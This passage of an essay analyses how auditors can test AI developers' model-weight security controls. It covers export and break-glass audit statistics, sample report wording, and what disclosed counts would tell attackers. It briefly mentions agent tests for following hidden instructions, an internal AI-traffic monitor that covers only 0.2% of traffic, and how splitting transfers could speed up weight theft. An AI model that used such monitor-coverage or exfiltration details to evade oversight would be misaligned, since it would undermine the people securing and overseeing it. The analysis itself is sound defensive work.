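Gomez and colleagues consider a team of internal auditors who report to the company's board. They say the team could cover weight protection and incident response, and they describe four audit schedules: annual, semi-annual or quarterly, ad hoc, and continuous. If a developer exports its weights six times a year, four quarterly audits will examine the same six exports as one annual audit, but the quarterly auditors would reach each export while people still remember it. An ad hoc review after every export or break-glass session would be better still, and would leave records that the SOC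 2 auditor could inspect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, also calls for outside scrutiny. Anthropic says it pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring an outside evaluator to test how its models behave, without anyone examining its exports.

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines SOC 2 with a standard called AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

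The accounting firm Schellman describes AIUC-1 as designed specifically for the risks of AI agents. CFO Dive reports that one of KPMG's AI products underwent more than 900 technical tests for its certificate, including attempts to make it invent facts or follow hidden instructions. The AIUC-1 tests seem unlikely to help with rarely used controls, because a tester can run an agent hundreds of times on demand but cannot produce hundreds of genuine weight exports. The SOC 2 part presumably follows the existing rules, under which the auditor discloses that a control did not operate.

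### A hypothetical year

Suppose that over 12 months a developer approved 40 requests for privileged access to weights, exported weights six times, used break-glass access twice, replaced its root key once and had no known theft. The 40 requests exclude export approvals, so the auditor counts each event once.

| Event | Number | Source of the list | Best test | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate if all were clean | What remains unknown |
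|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged approval | 40 | Storage and key-service logs, matched to approvals | Inspect all 40, then attempt access with one approval | 7% | Whether approvers read the requests carefully |
| Export | 6 | Storage and network logs, cloud bills and the receiving sites' records | Inspect all six and attend the planned ones | 39% | Whether a copy left by a route that nobody logs |
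| Break-glass access | 2 | Alarm records that administrators cannot edit | Examine both sessions and their reviews | 78% | Whether the procedure would work in a different emergency |
| Root-key rotation | 1 | Key creation dates and the rotation schedule | Watch the rotation | 95% | Whether staff could replace a stolen key quickly |
| Response to a theft | 0 | Alerts, outside warnings and a search for unexplained transfers | Hold an unannounced drill and an independent attack test | None | Whether a theft went unnoticed, and how staff would respond to one |

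Many auditors would test a sample of 25 of the 40 approvals. If one of the 40 was improper, they would have a 38% chance of missing it. Testing the other 15 would remove that risk and take only five hours, at 20 minutes each.

The auditor can compare the recorded exports with the developer's product announcements. If the developer released three models that year and each runs on three outside cloud platforms, there should have been at least nine exports. If only six were recorded, the auditor should find out how the other three copies reached the platforms.

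Six clean exports are only weak evidence that future exports will be clean. A customer who knows nothing else about the developer should put the chance that the next six will also be clean at only about 54%. The estimate should be much higher if the customer also knows that software blocks any export without two approvals, and that the auditor tried to bypass the block and failed.

Two break-glass sessions are even less informative, especially if the same engineer opened the account for the same kind of outage both times. The auditor should look closely at how soon someone reviewed each session and what the reviewer examined.

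A single deviation would raise the upper bound from 7% to 11% for privileged approvals, from 39% to 58% for exports and from 78% to 97% for break-glass access. An auditor could reasonably accept one late approval among 40 after finding the cause. One unapproved export in six is harder to accept because the developer may never get the exported copy back. Such an export should probably lead to a qualified opinion unless another control protected the weights.

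The auditor can at least check whether the controls give staff enough time to respond to a theft. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If staff need 90 minutes to stop a transfer, the developer has to limit outgoing data to less than about 3 gigabits per second, even if someone notices the theft immediately. At 100 megabits per second, the copy would take about 44 hours. The auditor can test the limit directly and measure the response time in a drill. A thief could copy the weights faster by dividing them among several routes, so the limit should apply to the combined traffic on all routes.

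### The same developer over three months

Now suppose the audit period is only three months of that year. If the events happened at random times, the auditor would expect to find about a quarter of them:

| Event | Average in three months | Chance of none | Example period | 95% upper bound if all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged approval | 10 | Almost zero | 10 | 26% |
| Export | 1.5 | 18% | 2 | 78% |
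| Break-glass access | 0.5 | 56% | 0 | None |
| Root-key rotation | 0.25 | 75% | 0 | None |
| Response to a theft | 0 | 100% | 0 | None |

A three-month period has about a 9% chance of including at least one export, one use of break-glass access and the root-key rotation. In the example period, three of the five controls did not operate. The auditor could still give a clean opinion that would look much like the one for the whole year.

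The 18% chance of no exports may be too low, because exports probably cluster around model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major releases. A developer that kept exactly to that schedule would have no release, and perhaps no exports, in about one in six three-month periods.

A developer that chooses its own audit dates could also keep a known problem out of the audit. If the March rotation went badly, an audit period from April to June would exclude it. A customer should ask when the last rotation took place and why the developer chose those three months.

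But a developer can also choose the dates of the audit period to give the auditor more to examine. It could start the period just before a planned export, or bring the annual rotation forward by a few weeks. It could also hold its break-glass drill during the period. A short first report would then contain some evidence on most of the rare controls, though it would still be weaker than evidence from a full year.

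### Wording that would give readers the numbers

Companies tend to announce an audit's result without saying how much the auditor had to test. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, reports "no exceptions identified" in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* and offers a public SOC 3 summary. The announcement does not give the number of events the auditor examined. minware's auditor also found no exceptions, but nine of the company's 79 controls never operated.

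For the hypothetical developer, an auditor could write:

> From January 1 to December 31, the company recorded 40 approved requests for privileged access to model weights, six exports of weights, two uses of break-glass access and one rotation of the root encryption key. We tested all of these events and found no deviations. We took the list of events from storage and key-service logs that the administrators of those systems could not change, and compared it with the approval records. The company also staged four events: two improper export requests, one use of the break-glass account and one simulated theft of weights. We examined all four and did not include them in the figures above. The company recorded no actual theft of weights, so it did not use its procedure for responding to one, and we did not test whether that procedure operated effectively. We searched the records of outgoing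 data for unexplained transfers and found none.

The word "recorded" matters because the auditor cannot rule out an event that left no trace. If the auditor tested only some of the events, the auditor should state both numbers, as in "We tested 25 of the 40 requests, which we chose at random." If an officer approved one of the improper requests, the auditor should report that too, because it is evidence about how officers handle real ones.

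For the three-month period, the auditor could add:

> The company did not use break-glass access or rotate its root encryption key during this period. It last rotated the key on March 12, before the period began. We did not test that rotation.

The system description should define each event. Otherwise a developer could call a transfer to a cloud provider a "deployment" and leave it out of the list of exports. For theft, the definition of a "critical safety incident" proposed in Anthropic's policy framework (2026) could serve as a starting point. It includes the unauthorized exfiltration of a model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification. Under this definition, an export to the correct site with one approval missing would probably count as a deviation but not a theft.

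This wording fits best near the auditor's opinion, with the details in the table of test results. The auditors of ATPI and Discourse already gave numbers for a few controls, such as five new employees or four quarterly reviews, so practice would not change much. It would also add little work, since the auditor needs these numbers to plan the tests.

### What the numbers would reveal to an attacker

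Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns apply to counts of weight-access events.

An attacker who reads that a developer exported its weights six times learns that copies exist at other sites, and may look for the least secure one. But attackers can often learn this from product announcements and news about data centers. They cannot tell from a yearly total published months later when the next export will happen. Monthly figures would help an attacker more because they could show a pattern, such as a burst of exports two weeks before each release.

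A count of zero could help an attacker more. If nobody has used or practiced the break-glass procedure for two years, its alarm may no longer work, and a dishonest employee might risk misusing it. The developer can fix this weakness by holding a drill. A dishonest employee may already know the count is zero, even if the developer hides it from customers.

Details of a deviation are more sensitive than a total. It is fairly safe to report that one export lacked a second approval, but a thief who read that deputies approve exports in August without reading them would know when and how to get one approved. The auditor can describe the type of failure in the report and give the developer the rest privately. It is also best to leave out the number of people who can approve exports, because an attacker could use it to work out how many people there are to bribe or impersonate.

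If officers know that the developer always plants two improper requests a year, they may relax after catching the second. The developer should change the number from year to year and disclose it only after the period ends.

Anthropic has published figures that an attacker could probably use more easily than a yearly total of exports. The August risk report disclosed that one of its internal monitors examined only 0.2% of some AI traffic, and that staff reviewed about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. Anthropic withheld the specific ways to disable the monitoring. A developer could likewise publish the totals for weight access and withhold the methods.

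The exact numbers could also go only to the customers and others who receive the restricted Type II report, while a public SOC 3 report gives ranges. From "five to nine exports", a reader could work out that the upper bound is between 28% and 45%, which is nearly as useful as knowing that it is 39%. Zero should always appear as zero, because a range such as "zero to four" would hide whether the auditor had anything to test.

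If a developer believes that even ranges are too sensitive to disclose, it could ask the auditor to judge the decision to withhold them. Anthropic similarly asks reviewers who see the redacted text of its risk reports to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

Publishing the numbers could also change how staff behave. An engineer might hesitate to use break-glass access during a serious outage because it would add to a figure that customers see, or a manager might combine three exports into one request. The auditor can detect combined requests by counting exports from the storage logs, treating each copy to each site as a separate export. Hesitation is harder to detect, and the developer's managers would have to make clear that nobody will be blamed for using break-glass access in a real emergency.
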